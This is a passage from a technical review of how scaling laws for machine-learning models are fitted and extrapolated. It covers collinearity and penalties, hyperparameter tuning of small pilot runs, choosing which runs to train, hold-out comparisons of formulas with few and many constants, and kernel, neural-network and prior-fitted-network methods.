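Apart from a constant, this is the model-size term, 1/Nᵃ, multiplied by N to the power a − b. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, a − b is 0.06. Over a fifteen-fold range of model sizes, N to the power 0.06 changes by only 18%, and nothing else distinguishes the effect of data from the effect of model size. The ladder would have to span a 100,000-fold range of sizes for that factor to double. Changing the number of tokens per parameter separates the two effects far more effectively. Going from 20 to 400 at one model size cuts the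 data term by a factor of 2.3 and leaves the model-size term unchanged.

The formula also explains why the condition number for A and B grows as the inverse square of the gap. When the gap is small, N to the power a − b is close to 1 + (a − b) ln N, so the part of the data term that differs from the model-size term is proportional to a − b. Least squares uses squares and products of the predictors, so the information about how to split the effect between A and B is proportional to (a − b)², while the information about their combined effect hardly changes. The condition number is the ratio of the combined information to the split information, so halving the gap from 0.06 to 0.03 roughly quadruples it.

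Kricheli and colleagues then trained about 1,900 language models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, to see how much this matters in practice. One design used 12 ratios, all between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, from 10 to 276 million tokens, so its ratios ran from roughly 0.2 to 55. They fitted four scaling laws to runs on five text collections and tested the fits from both designs on the same held-out runs, which used somewhat larger models or somewhat more data.

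| | Ratios from 1 to 5 | Spread-out grid |
|---|---|---|
| R² on the fitted runs | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| R² on the held-out runs | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| Root-mean-square error on the held-out runs | 0.237 | 0.156 |

The spread-out design had the lower held-out error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. The comparisons are far from independent, since they are 50 combinations of text, law and training epoch, each refitted with 30 random seeds. But the spread-out design also had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations, so the result doesn't depend on a few lucky fits.

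It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from better conditioning. The proof that spread-out runs predict better covers a single ratio, not 12. The largest gap among the 50 combinations, an R² of 0.51 against 0.91, occurred with Kaplan and colleagues' formula, and Kricheli and colleagues attribute it to bias in that formula rather than poor conditioning. The advantage also differed between the two groups of held-out runs. The spread-out design predicted better in 98.7% of comparisons on the group that extended its own grid, but in 72.1% on the group that extended the narrow range of ratios, where the two designs did about equally well on two of the five text collections.

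The narrow design gave worse forecasts but a closer fit to its own runs. Kricheli and colleagues call this overfitting, though runs with similar ratios may also be easier to fit because they vary less. A leave-one-out check would probably not have revealed the problem. With about 120 runs and five constants, the average leverage is only about 4%, so the leave-one-out errors would be only slightly larger than the ordinary fitting errors and would still be lower for the narrow design. Leave-one-out error can be used to compare fits to the same runs, but it is a poor way to compare different sets of runs.

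A fit that forecasts better can still have untrustworthy constants. In one pair of fits to the Wikipedia text, the estimated best model size grew as compute to the power 0.36 under the narrow design and 0.68 under the spread-out design. With 10,000 times the compute, the best model would be 28 times as large according to the narrow fit and 525 times as large according to the spread-out fit. The spread-out fit also had a loss floor of zero, which isn't plausible for text.

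The advantage shrank when the two designs had the same number of runs. Kricheli and colleagues formed every possible subset of the 12 ratios and paired each with a spread-out set of the same size. When the subset had too little variety by their criterion, the spread-out set did better in 68.5% of comparisons for the five-parameter law. That share was 77% to 88% on web and encyclopaedia text, but only about half on synthetic textbooks and scientific papers.

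Results from other teams' models are weaker still. Kricheli and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten public releases of training results from nine studies. At their standard threshold, a condition number of 100, spread-out subsets won only 47% of pairs on the five releases with fully trained runs, and 50% on all ten. Where the spread-out subset met the threshold and the other didn't, it won 53% to 76% of pairs, but mostly when they relaxed the threshold to 10,000 or more.

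For models of a billion parameters or more, none of the subsets from the five fully trained releases met the threshold of 100, so at that size the test compared only weak designs. The theory still gives a good reason to vary the ratio when the planned model will use a different one. But the 97.3% figure applies to very small models and short extrapolations, and a developer shouldn't expect a similar advantage on a larger ladder.

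### Merging terms instead of penalising them

The reduced law that Kricheli and colleagues recommend for a ladder with one ratio treats the two exponents as equal, which lets A and B combine into a single coefficient:

$$L = E + \frac{\psi}{N^{a}}, \qquad \psi = A + \frac{B}{k^{a}}.$$

The runs can determine ψ far more precisely than A. On a single ratio, with the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues reported, the calculated confidence interval for A is on the order of 10,000 times as wide as the one for ψ.

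Merging the terms loses little accuracy as long as the ratio stays the same. The earlier example with two pilot runs in effect tested this, using a single power law above a known floor at 20 tokens per parameter. It predicted a loss of 1.93 for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.94 from the two-term formula. The reduced law therefore provides most of the benefit an analyst might want from a penalty on A and B. It also makes the missing information obvious, because it has no separate coefficient for data. A ridge fit to runs with one ratio still produces that coefficient, which the analyst might mistake for a measurement.

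The reduced law still has the problem of the floor, though. It has three constants, as many as the law in Mlodozeniec and Frei's simulation, and a short ladder can leave E and a just as poorly determined.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a similar simplification on real runs. They fitted the five-parameter law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, then refitted it with the two exponents forced to be equal, which is like putting an infinitely strong penalty on the difference between them. The constraint slightly improved the forecast for a model with 268 million parameters but worsened the forecasts for models with 67 and 134 million. Improving the training helped much more. Tuning the training settings separately for each combination of model size and data halved the mean squared error of the 268-million-parameter forecast, and lowering the learning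 rate towards the end of training cut it by 98%.

### Poorly tuned small models

Those settings, called hyperparameters, are chosen before training starts and include the learning rate. A scaling law normally describes the best loss a model of each size can reach, so a badly chosen setting puts a run's loss above the curve. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings at each size, fitted a law to the best results, and varied how many combinations they tried.

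| Combinations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Law not yet clear enough to estimate |
| 64 | Law clearly visible, but forecasts imprecise |
| 256 | Accurate law |

Small models need more tuning than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance that at least one gets that close is 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%.

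Unlike the random noise in the five-run example, errors from poor tuning can only make a run's loss too high, and they tend to be largest for the smallest models. Suppose poor tuning adds 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 to the log excess losses of the five runs, from smallest to largest, which makes the smallest run's excess loss about 10% too high. If there is no other noise, the five points still lie exactly on a straight line, but the line is steeper. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, it predicts an excess loss about 4.5% too low, even if the developer tunes the large model perfectly.

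The leave-one-out error in this example is zero, so the check does not show that the forecast is wrong. A ridge penalty of about 0.5 would flatten the line just enough to correct the forecast. But the line would then miss the pilot runs, so choosing the penalty by leave-one-out error would lead to no penalty. Retuning the smallest models is more reliable and usually takes little compute. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, if data grows in proportion to model size.

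However, thorough tuning isn't enough to identify the loss floor. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but had very different floors, and the floor determines the forecast when the extrapolation is long enough.

When Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, the choice between separate floors and a shared one changed which design appeared better in the long run. One design applies a normalisation step before the main calculation in each layer, and the other applies it after. They fitted the laws to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. With a separate floor for each design, normalising afterwards appeared to win eventually, at sizes beyond any they had trained. With a shared floor, normalising first stayed ahead. Both versions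 of the fit predicted the held-out size about equally well, so the check gave no reason to prefer either.

Sharing a floor is like putting an infinitely strong penalty on the difference between the floors. Here the assumption reversed the long-range conclusion without noticeably changing the error the team could measure. Lourie and colleagues prefer normalising first, partly because it does better near the data and is easier to tune, so their choice doesn't rest solely on the extrapolated curves.

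### Choosing which run to train next

An error in one pilot run can change the forecast much more than the same error in another. In the five-run example, the straight-line forecast at 10²⁴ FLOPs is a weighted sum of the five measured values, with weights of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 from the smallest run to the largest. An error in the largest run shifts the forecast by the full error. An error in the smallest run shifts it by 60% of the error in the opposite direction, and an error in the second-smallest or middle run shifts it by only 20%.

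Lourie and colleagues use the same reasoning to divide a tuning budget between model sizes. Their formula gives many tries to the smallest models, which need little compute and have a large weight, and relatively few to mid-sized ones. It also accounts for the difficulty of tuning. With M random tries and an effective number of hyperparameters γ, the expected tuning error shrinks as M to the power −2/γ. Quadrupling the number of tries cuts the error to a sixteenth when only one hyperparameter matters, but only to half when four do. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tested the full procedure.

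The best choice of runs also depends on the results of earlier runs, so the developer may do better to choose them one at a time. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called SL². After each run, SL² refits the law from 64 starting points and keeps several plausible fits, each with an estimate of its own uncertainty. The forecast for the target can be uncertain because each fit is imprecise or because the fits give different forecasts. SL² estimates how much each possible next run would reduce the combined uncertainty, divides that by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4, and picks the run with the highest score.

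The tests used eight collections of completed experiments and 65 scaling laws. The method could see a run's result only after the run's cost was deducted from its budget, and it had to predict the results of held-out runs, most of them larger and more expensive. In most tasks, the budget was up to 10% of the total cost of the available runs. It was 50% in two tasks whose runs had similar costs.

| Runs used in the fit | Average R² on the target runs |
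|---|---|
| Cheapest half of the available runs | 0.32 |
| Random choice within the budget | 0.34 |
| Most expensive half | 0.61 |
| All available runs | 0.71 |
| Chosen to reduce uncertainty at the target, using only the best current fit | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.79 |

Choosing runs for their effect on the target forecast accounts for most of the gain. Tracking several plausible fits added only 0.02 to R² on average, although it helped more in some cases. For one law relating loss to learning rate and batch size, Li and colleagues fitted the cheapest 12% of runs from 2,048 starting points and found many separate solutions. Those with the lowest error on the cheap runs often predicted the expensive ones poorly. On that law, SL² reached an R² of 0.71 with 5% of the budget, against 0.57 for the version that used only the best current fit.

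A selection of runs can do better than the full set because the formulas being fitted are approximations. More data would normally help if the formula were correct, but many low-compute runs can pull the fit towards a range where the curve behaves differently. Leaving out some of the smallest runs can therefore reduce bias in a way that a general penalty on the coefficients can't. The selection still has to keep enough variety, since using only the half of the runs with the most compute did worse than using them all.

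These results come from much larger pools of runs than most developers have. Before scoring any candidates, SL² trains the cheapest runs, 2.5 for each parameter in the law. For the five-parameter law, that is about 13 runs, more than many complete ladders contain. Results were also mixed at very small budgets. At 1% of the total cost, every method scored the lowest possible R² on one of the eight tasks. Li and colleagues add that the method may be unreliable if performance changes abruptly beyond the pilot range and the chosen formula has no term for such a change.

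## Hold-out contests between formulas with few and many parameters

Extra parameters let a formula follow a bend in the pilot runs, but the series of runs has to be long and varied enough to show how large the bend is. Zhao and Ren, in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, compared simpler formulas with ones that had more parameters on two series of published training runs, one short and one long. The simpler formula forecast better on the short series, and the one with more parameters did better on the long series.

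### Five runs and two hundred

The short ladder came from Pythia, a public suite of language models by the research group EleutherAI. Zhao and Ren fitted the formulas to the five smallest models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of the three largest, with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. The loss was measured on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and model size was the only input.

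The two-constant formula is a power law without a loss floor, and the three-constant formula adds the floor. The five-constant formula takes its main exponent from the three-constant fit and adds three correction terms. All its exponents are fixed in advance, so fitting it is a linear regression.

| Constants | Error on the fitted models | Error on the larger models | Error on the larger models, deduplicated training text | Condition number |
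|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 22.0% | 22.1% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.9% | 10.2% | 32 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 33.4% | 23.3% | 98,000 |

Each added constant improved the fit to the pilot runs, but the formula with three constants gave the best forecasts. The formula without a floor gave a forecast 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. With five constants, the predictors were almost perfectly collinear over the 20-fold range of model sizes.

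Zhao and Ren had already stabilised the five-constant fit by discarding one combination of coefficients that the runs barely determined. Ridge would have shrunk that combination rather than removing it entirely. Discarding it left four free combinations for five runs, and the forecasts were still the worst of the three fits on both versions of the suite. This doesn't count against penalties in general, because a much stronger penalty on the three correction terms alone would have returned the fit to roughly the three-constant curve.

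The long ladder consists of 245 runs from Hoffmann and colleagues' study. Zhao and Ren used the 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters as pilots and held out the other 24, which go up to about 16 billion. They compared two formulas on these runs. One is a separable power law, with one term for model size and one for data. The other is a log-quadratic surface, which predicts log L from log N, log D, their squares and their product, and so has six coefficients, counting the intercept.

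Both fits used the 205 pilot runs with a loss of at most 3.15. On the 23 held-out runs that also met this limit, the average error was 1.34% for the power law and 0.79% for the surface. On all 24 held-out runs, the errors rose to 2.34% and 1.86%, which implies that each fit missed the remaining run by about 25%. A power law fitted to all 221 pilot runs had an average error of 1.96% on the same 24, almost as low as the surface's. Dropping high-loss runs therefore mattered about as much as the choice of formula.

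The log-quadratic surface is also a linear regression, but it has no penalty. It worked with about 34 runs per coefficient, whereas the five-constant Pythia fit had one run per constant. The Pythia test also extrapolated further, to models 8.6 times as large as the largest pilot, compared with about four times in the other test. A quadratic is risky over longer extrapolations because it has no floor, and wherever it curves, the predicted loss eventually heads towards zero or infinity.

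Lower forecast error didn't always lead to better decisions. Zhao and Ren used the fits to choose among completed runs at the four highest compute levels. When they picked the run with the lowest predicted loss, picks based on the surface were on average 0.007 nats worse than the best available run, against 0.014 for the trimmed power law. When they picked the run nearest the recommended model size, the surface did worse, with an average gap of 0.071 nats against 0.039.

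### One extra constant for the interaction of size and data

The five-parameter law adds separate terms for model size and data, so it assumes that the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* relaxes this with a single extra exponent, k:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{k}.$$

The formula reduces to the five-parameter law when k is 1. If k is below 1, extra data lowers the loss more for larger models. The fitted k was 0.41 on Farseer, a public grid of runs, and 0.31 on the study's own SK-Grid.

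The study compared this six-parameter law with the five-parameter law and the nine-parameter Farseer law, in which the data exponent changes with model size. It fitted them to 302 runs from the Farseer grid and repeated the test on SK-Grid, which has 134 configurations, including the held-out ones. Errors are averages, expressed as percentages of the loss.

| Held-out runs | Five-parameter law | Skaling law (6) | Farseer law (9) |
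|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid: random runs | 0.77 | 0.41 | 1.73 |
| Farseer grid: larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 2.37 |
| Farseer grid: more data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 4.13 |
| Farseer grid: beyond the grid, 7 runs | 2.46 | 2.31 | 2.43 |
| SK-Grid: random runs | 0.81 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| SK-Grid: larger models | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| SK-Grid: more data | 1.44 | 0.58 | 4.45 |
| SK-Grid: beyond the grid, 3 runs | 5.17 | 0.70 | 3.98 |

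Adding one constant lowered the error in every row, while adding four usually raised it. The nine-constant law is also harder to fit, and the researchers tried several optimisers without much improvement. The longest extrapolations are less conclusive. The three laws were nearly tied on the Farseer grid. On SK-Grid, the six-constant law was far ahead at about ten times the compute of the grid's largest run, but that result comes from three models.

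The Skaling law's extra constant helped more when the pilot runs used less compute. The researchers kept only two edges of each grid, one with small models trained for many different durations and the other with models of many sizes trained briefly. On the Farseer grid, this cut compute by a factor of ten. The five-parameter law's error on the seven largest runs rose from 2.46% to 9.82%, while the Skaling law's fell from 2.31% to 1.51%. Using less pilot compute therefore doesn't necessarily call for a simpler formula. Runs along the edges have extreme ratios of tokens to parameters, where the five-parameter law fits worst.

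The advantage nearly disappeared on Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, where k was about 0.77. On the largest models, the Skaling law had an error of 1.28% and the five-parameter law had an error of 1.16%. On the runs with the most data, their errors were 0.51% and 0.63%, respectively. Differences in how each team tuned its training settings may partly explain why the interaction varies between datasets, according to the study.

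Much simpler curves did better in another of the study's tests. The researchers sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter and held out the eight runs with the most compute in each. They then fitted a three-constant power law in compute to each group's remaining runs, and fitted each of the other laws once to the remaining runs from all the groups.

| Fit | Constants | Error, all 14 ratios | Error, 10 to 40 tokens per parameter |
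|---|---|---|---|
| Separate power law for each ratio | 3 each | 0.99% | 0.77% |
| Five-parameter law | 5 | 2.34% | 3.47% |
| Skaling law | 6 | 0.60% | 0.88% |
| Farseer law | 9 | 0.80% | 1.20% |

A developer who plans to keep the same ratio could therefore do well with a three-constant curve, at least at ordinary ratios. Together, the separate curves have 42 constants, so they aren't an especially simple description of the whole grid. They also can't predict the loss at a ratio where the developer has no pilot runs.

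Whether the Farseer law or the five-parameter law had the lower error depended on which runs were held out. The Farseer law's error was about twice as large when the test held out the runs with the most data, but about a third as large when the test held out the runs with the most compute at each ratio.

A law that forecasts well can also have unreliable constants, as with the near-equal fits that diverged in Mlodozeniec and Frei's simulation. On the Farseer grid, the fitted loss floor was 0.45 under the five-parameter law and 0.03 under the Skaling law. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the recommended ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter under the five-parameter law and between 20 and 40 under the Skaling law.

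### Broken power laws and their larger relatives

A broken power law can bend at several points but has only one input variable. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several inputs, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate, and adds terms for overfitting, badly chosen training settings and the limit each input imposes when the others are plentiful.

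Caballero and colleagues' formula had the lowest extrapolation error on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the loss of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, its root-mean-square error in log loss was 0.004, against 0.017 for the five-parameter law. The comparison also included three simplified versions of the formula. Caballero and colleagues prove that, with enough breaks, these versions can approximate the same curves as the full formula, so its advantage over them comes from having the right structure built in rather than from being able to fit more shapes.

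They also varied the number of fitting points from 9 to 900 and reported that the formula extrapolates accurately from a small number. The evidence is a set of plots for one toy task, sparse parity, in which a network has to learn whether the sum of four hidden bits out of 40 is odd or even. In the main experiment, each point is the average of more than 100 training runs. This averaging reduces noise, so nine of these points are much more informative than nine ordinary pilot runs.

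In a simulation without noise, the formula extrapolated accurately past a break only when some of the fitting points were close enough to the break. A flexible formula can locate and continue a bend only if the bend already affects the results in the pilot range.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) compared four formulas on models that predict how a scene will change when a robot acts. They fitted the formulas to 47 checkpoints from models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then forecast the prediction error of 33 checkpoints from models with 4 and 8 billion. The two test sets were recordings from a real robot (DROID) and a simulated kitchen (RoboCasa). The models' prediction error levels off near 0.2 on both sets, and the formulas' forecasting errors below are in units of 0.001 on the same scale.

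| Formula | Constants | DROID | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Second-order power law | 4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken power law, one break | 6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified law in N and D | 19 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The second-order law makes log excess error a quadratic function of log compute, so the slope changes steadily with log compute. On DROID, the fitted excess error is roughly proportional to compute^−0.22 near 10²⁰ FLOPs and to compute^−0.43 near 10²² FLOPs. As with Pythia, a formula with an intermediate number of parameters forecast best, though here the formula with the most parameters beat the one with the fewest on one of the two test sets.

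Zholus and colleagues chose the second-order law because it had the lowest error on the large models, which probably makes that error somewhat optimistic. The 47 checkpoints also come from only six model sizes, and checkpoints of the same size share much of their training. Such data can't determine much. On RoboCasa, for example, the broken power law's fitted break is at 2.6 × 10³⁶ FLOPs, more than ten trillion times the compute of the largest model. The break term therefore adds a gentle curve within the data and doesn't describe any change the researchers observed.

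*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) relied on its hold-out even more heavily. It predicted loss from model size and the number of copies of a model trained in parallel. For each formula, the researchers started the fit from 256 random points and kept the constants with the lowest error on the held-out models, which had 2.4 billion parameters. The formulas with more constants beat both a power law and an additive law on those same models. But the extra constants also gave them more ways to fit the held-out models by chance in one of the 256 attempts, so the comparison favours them.

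### How the hold-out rule changes the ranking

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, tested the same formulas in several ways on nine grids of runs. Their own formula is for training that may repeat data. It uses D for the number of unique examples and T for the total number seen, including repeats:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + \frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}.$$

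The last term in h represents overfitting, which grows with model size and shrinks with unique data. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. Bryant and Liu calculate L₀ instead of fitting it, which leaves eight constants to fit.

They measured the error on the fitted runs, on random fifths of the data held out in turn, and on the tenth of runs with the most compute. The ranking of the formulas changed between tests, both on Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and on small models that the pair trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The errors are in log loss, so 0.01 is about 1%.

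| Runs and test | Bryant and Liu (8) | Repeated-data law (7) | Five-parameter law | Farseer law (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues: fitted runs | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues: random fifths | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues: most compute | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| TinyStories: fitted runs | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.261 |
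| TinyStories: random fifths | 0.076 | 0.084 | 0.138 | 0.258 |
| TinyStories: most compute | 0.183 | 0.079 | 0.167 | 0.127 |

(The seven-constant law is an earlier extension of the five-parameter law to repeated data.)

On Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, the eight-constant formula predicted worst of the four when random fifths of the runs were held out, and best when the runs with the most compute were held out. On TinyStories, it was best on the random test and worst on the highest-compute runs. The random test mostly measures interpolation. An analyst who used it to choose a formula would have rejected the one that extrapolated best on Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and picked the one that extrapolated worst on TinyStories.

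The eight-constant formula did poorly in the random test on Hoffmann and colleagues' runs because of a single bad fold. Its error ranged from 0.005 to 0.090 across the five folds, and without the worst fold its average would have been about 0.0125, the lowest in that row. The random test therefore correctly indicated that the fit could be unstable, but it was misleading about which formula would forecast best from the full set of pilot runs.

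Across all nine grids, Bryant and Liu ran 18 tests that held out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data. Their formula had the lowest median error in 16. This is strong evidence that a formula with eight constants can predict better than one with five when there are plenty of runs, but most of the extrapolations were short. The smallest grid had 35 runs, and each test on it held out only four.

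A broken power law did poorly in these tests because it couldn't separate the effects of model size and data, not because of its number of constants. Bryant and Liu followed the standard practice of fitting it to a single combined variable. On the highest-compute runs from Hoffmann and colleagues, its error was 0.068 with one break and 0.067 with two, about three times that of the five-parameter law.

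Bryant and Liu tested a longer extrapolation on the seven large Farseer runs that *Skaling* also predicted, which used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in the grid. The eight-constant formula had the lowest error. The Farseer law's error was slightly higher, and the five-parameter law's was much higher. In *Skaling*, the Farseer and five-parameter laws were almost tied on the same runs. The difference may be partly because Bryant and Liu fitted all 400 configurations in the grid, whereas *Skaling* left out the grid's largest models and longest training runs. If so, how two formulas compare on the same target runs depends on how close the pilot runs come to those targets.

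Forward hold-outs can also supply error bars. Bryant and Liu sort the runs by compute, fit the formula to the 40% that used the least, and record the errors on the rest. They repeat this, raising the cutoff by 5 percentage points at a time until it passes 85%, then set a 90% interval from the spread of all the recorded errors. The interval includes errors from an imperfect formula, which the usual intervals leave out. But the method relies on the next extrapolation being about as hard as the earlier ones, and it needs many runs, because with eight pilot runs the first fit would use only three.

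### A forecast made before the large runs

*Predict before you train* used the five-parameter law for its particle-physics forecast, which came within 1% for five later models trained with up to 113 times the pilot compute. The study fitted the law to 136 points, each the lowest loss from several learning rates and random seeds. The forecasts held up despite a modest change in training, since the large models made about 2.8 passes through the data and the pilot runs made less than one.

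The 1% figure makes the test look harder than it was, because the five losses ranged only from 0.758 to 0.786. A forecaster who knew their average in advance and predicted it for every model would have been off by about 0.9% on average. The law still did well, with an average error of 0.26%, and it accounted for about 92% of the variation between the five models.

The runs didn't determine the law's constants well. Any loss floor from zero to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well, and the interval for the model-size exponent ran from 0.14 to 0.29. The study shows that five constants can be enough for a 113-fold extrapolation, but it tested no other formula, so it can't show whether a law with fewer or more constants would have done better.

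### What the contests reveal about penalties

None of these studies compares a ridge or lasso fit with an unpenalised version of the same fit on larger held-out runs. Zholus and colleagues put the same light penalty on squared parameters in all four of their fits, but didn't fit any of the formulas without it. The penalty probably changed the well-determined constants very little, because at a strength of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a parameter of 10 would add only 0.0003 to an objective measured in log error.

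Caballero and colleagues also penalise the squares of their exponents. To set the penalty's strength and the number of breaks, they describe splitting the pilot data so that no training point exceeds a validation point in every input at once, choosing the values with the lowest validation error, and then refitting to all the data. They too report no results without the penalty.

Bryant and Liu give more direct evidence on restricting a flexible formula. In one variant, they forced the two exponents in the overfitting term, γ and δ, to be equal, which in effect penalises their difference infinitely strongly. The errors below are for the runs with the most compute.

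| Grid | Separate exponents | Shared exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Language models with repeated data | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Farseer | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.127 | 1.136 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.083 | 0.290 |

Requiring a shared exponent barely reduced forecast accuracy on the published language-model grids and sometimes improved it. Most of those runs used each example once, so T and D were equal and the data provided little information about the overfitting term. On the image tasks, where small datasets and many repeats made overfitting important, the same restriction made the forecasts very inaccurate. Bryant and Liu interpret the shared exponent as useful regularisation when T and D are tightly linked. An ordinary penalty might have kept most of the benefit without the failures, because it would have allowed different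 exponents when the data clearly supported them.

Zhao and Ren tested ridge on larger models, but to predict the effect of the training mixture rather than scale. They fitted ridge and power laws to results from 512 models with a million parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 kinds of text, then used the fits to rank 64 mixtures for models with a billion parameters. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.37 for ridge on the mixture shares and 0.74 for power laws in one share at a time. On new mixtures at the original size, ridge's error was 0.45 nats, against 0.28 for the power laws. With 30 runs per predictor, the penalty is unlikely to be the main reason ridge did worse. Loss falls steeply as the share of a relevant kind of text rises from zero and then levels off, and a straight line can't fit that curve.

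A penalty can help more when a formula has many weakly determined terms. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li and colleagues fitted several formulas that predict loss from learning rate, batch size, model size and data. Even when they fitted the formulas to all the available runs, the R² on the test runs was 0.47 for a formula with 14 constants, −0.10 for one with 19 and −0.88 for one with 20. A negative R² means the formula did worse than predicting the test average for every run.

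Taking logs turns the 20-constant formula into a linear regression on 19 predictors. One of them, log D − log N, is the difference of two others, so the runs can't determine all the coefficients. This alone wouldn't change the predictions of a least-squares fit, but the formula also includes squares, products and reciprocals of the same four variables, and these nearly redundant terms cause errors in extrapolation. Ridge would give the regression a unique solution and could reduce those errors.

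## Neural networks, kernels and fits that borrow from other model families

A developer can fit a scaling curve with a neural network or kernel method using the pilot runs alone, or train a network on thousands or even millions of earlier curves so that it needs only a few points from the new one. Methods fitted to the pilot runs alone interpolate well but have a poor record in extrapolation. Networks trained on earlier curves forecast much better, because those curves serve roughly as a shrinkage target.

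### Flexible fits to a single set of runs

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, compared three ways of predicting loss from model size and data, using 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. They fitted the five-parameter law, a three-layer neural network and kernel ridge regression. The network had about 265,000 weights, more than a thousand for each run it learned from. Kernel ridge regression predicts

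$$f(x) = \bar y + \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i),$$

where x stands for log N and log D, ȳ is the average loss of the fitted runs, and k measures how similar the new run is to fitted run i. This is a linear fit with one coefficient per run, and a ridge-type penalty keeps the surface smooth.

The network and the kernel fit had just over half the law's mean squared error on the test runs, over 20 random splits with 80% of the runs for fitting and 20% for testing. Part of the problem is the form of the five-parameter law, which allows only one exponent for D. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate power law in D to each model size, the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. They recommend replacing the law with standard machine-learning regression.

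However, random splits mostly test interpolation. In Bryant and Liu's tests on runs from the same study, they did not reliably show which formula would extrapolate best. The comparison of the three fits therefore shows which method interpolates best between runs, not which one best predicts the results of a larger model.

Both flexible fits extrapolate poorly. The kernel's similarity measure decays exponentially with the square of the distance, so a run three units from a fitted run on the normalised axes has a similarity of only about 0.01. For a much larger model trained on much more data, every term in the kernel's sum approaches zero and the forecast returns to the average loss of the pilot runs, as it would under an extremely strong ridge penalty on the slope. The network's prediction instead approaches a straight line in its inputs, and its design includes no loss floor.

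Barkeshli and colleagues use the network to fill in losses between the runs, and don't rely on either fit for extrapolation. They find the lowest loss at each level of compute and fit a power law with a floor to those values. They usually had to trim the ends of the compute range by hand because the network's results there were unreliable. The final exponent was 0.16, against 0.178 from the five-parameter law. If both curves started from the same excess loss, the excess would be about 13% higher on the network-based curve after a thousandfold increase in compute.

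*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* tests how well similar methods extrapolate. One is Bayesian ridge regression, a penalised linear fit that estimates the strength of its penalty from the data. The researchers tried it with five sets of generic predictors, including polynomials, sine waves and splines. Splines did best, but their errors were still two to five times those of an unpenalised power law with two constants. A Gaussian process, a kernel method that also gives error bars, did better than the splines but worse than the power law, even after the researchers excluded curves on which it predicted impossible negative values.

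This is unusually direct evidence that penalising a linear fit can't make up for a poor choice of predictors. But these fits predicted the error itself rather than its logarithm, so none of them could produce a power law. The result therefore doesn't count against a penalised line on logarithmic axes.

### Training a network on simulated curves

The main method in the same study is a prior-data fitted network, which the researchers train once on simulated curves. TabPFN, which *Meta Models* used to correct its forecasts for the Delphi runs, is another network of this type.

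1. A program draws a random curve. Some curves fall smoothly, some have up to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. The falling stretches come from two formulas related to the power law, with random constants, and the program adds noise.
2. The program cuts the curve in two. The network sees the points before the cut and has to predict those after it.
3. The network outputs a probability for each of 1,000 ranges of values. Training raises the probability it gives to the range that contains the true value. The researchers repeated this for 1.6 million curves, which took under three hours on one processor.
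4. To forecast a real curve, the analyst enters the observed points and the scale of the planned run. The network returns a probability distribution in a single pass, without any refitting.

With enough training, the network's output approximates the Bayesian answer, which is an average over the simulated curves, weighted by how well each matches the observed points. The network can therefore forecast sensibly from very few points, as long as the real curve resembles the simulated ones.

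Under the rule for cutting the curves, the program never adds a later break if a curve is falling at the cut. The network therefore learns the strong assumption that a falling trend will continue and a rising one will eventually turn down. The researchers chose this rule because they consider unexpected breaks too hard to predict. The rule also means that the error bars leave out the risk that a steady trend will bend beyond the pilot runs.

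They tested the network on the later parts of real curves. The errors below are in log units, so 0.03 is about 3%.

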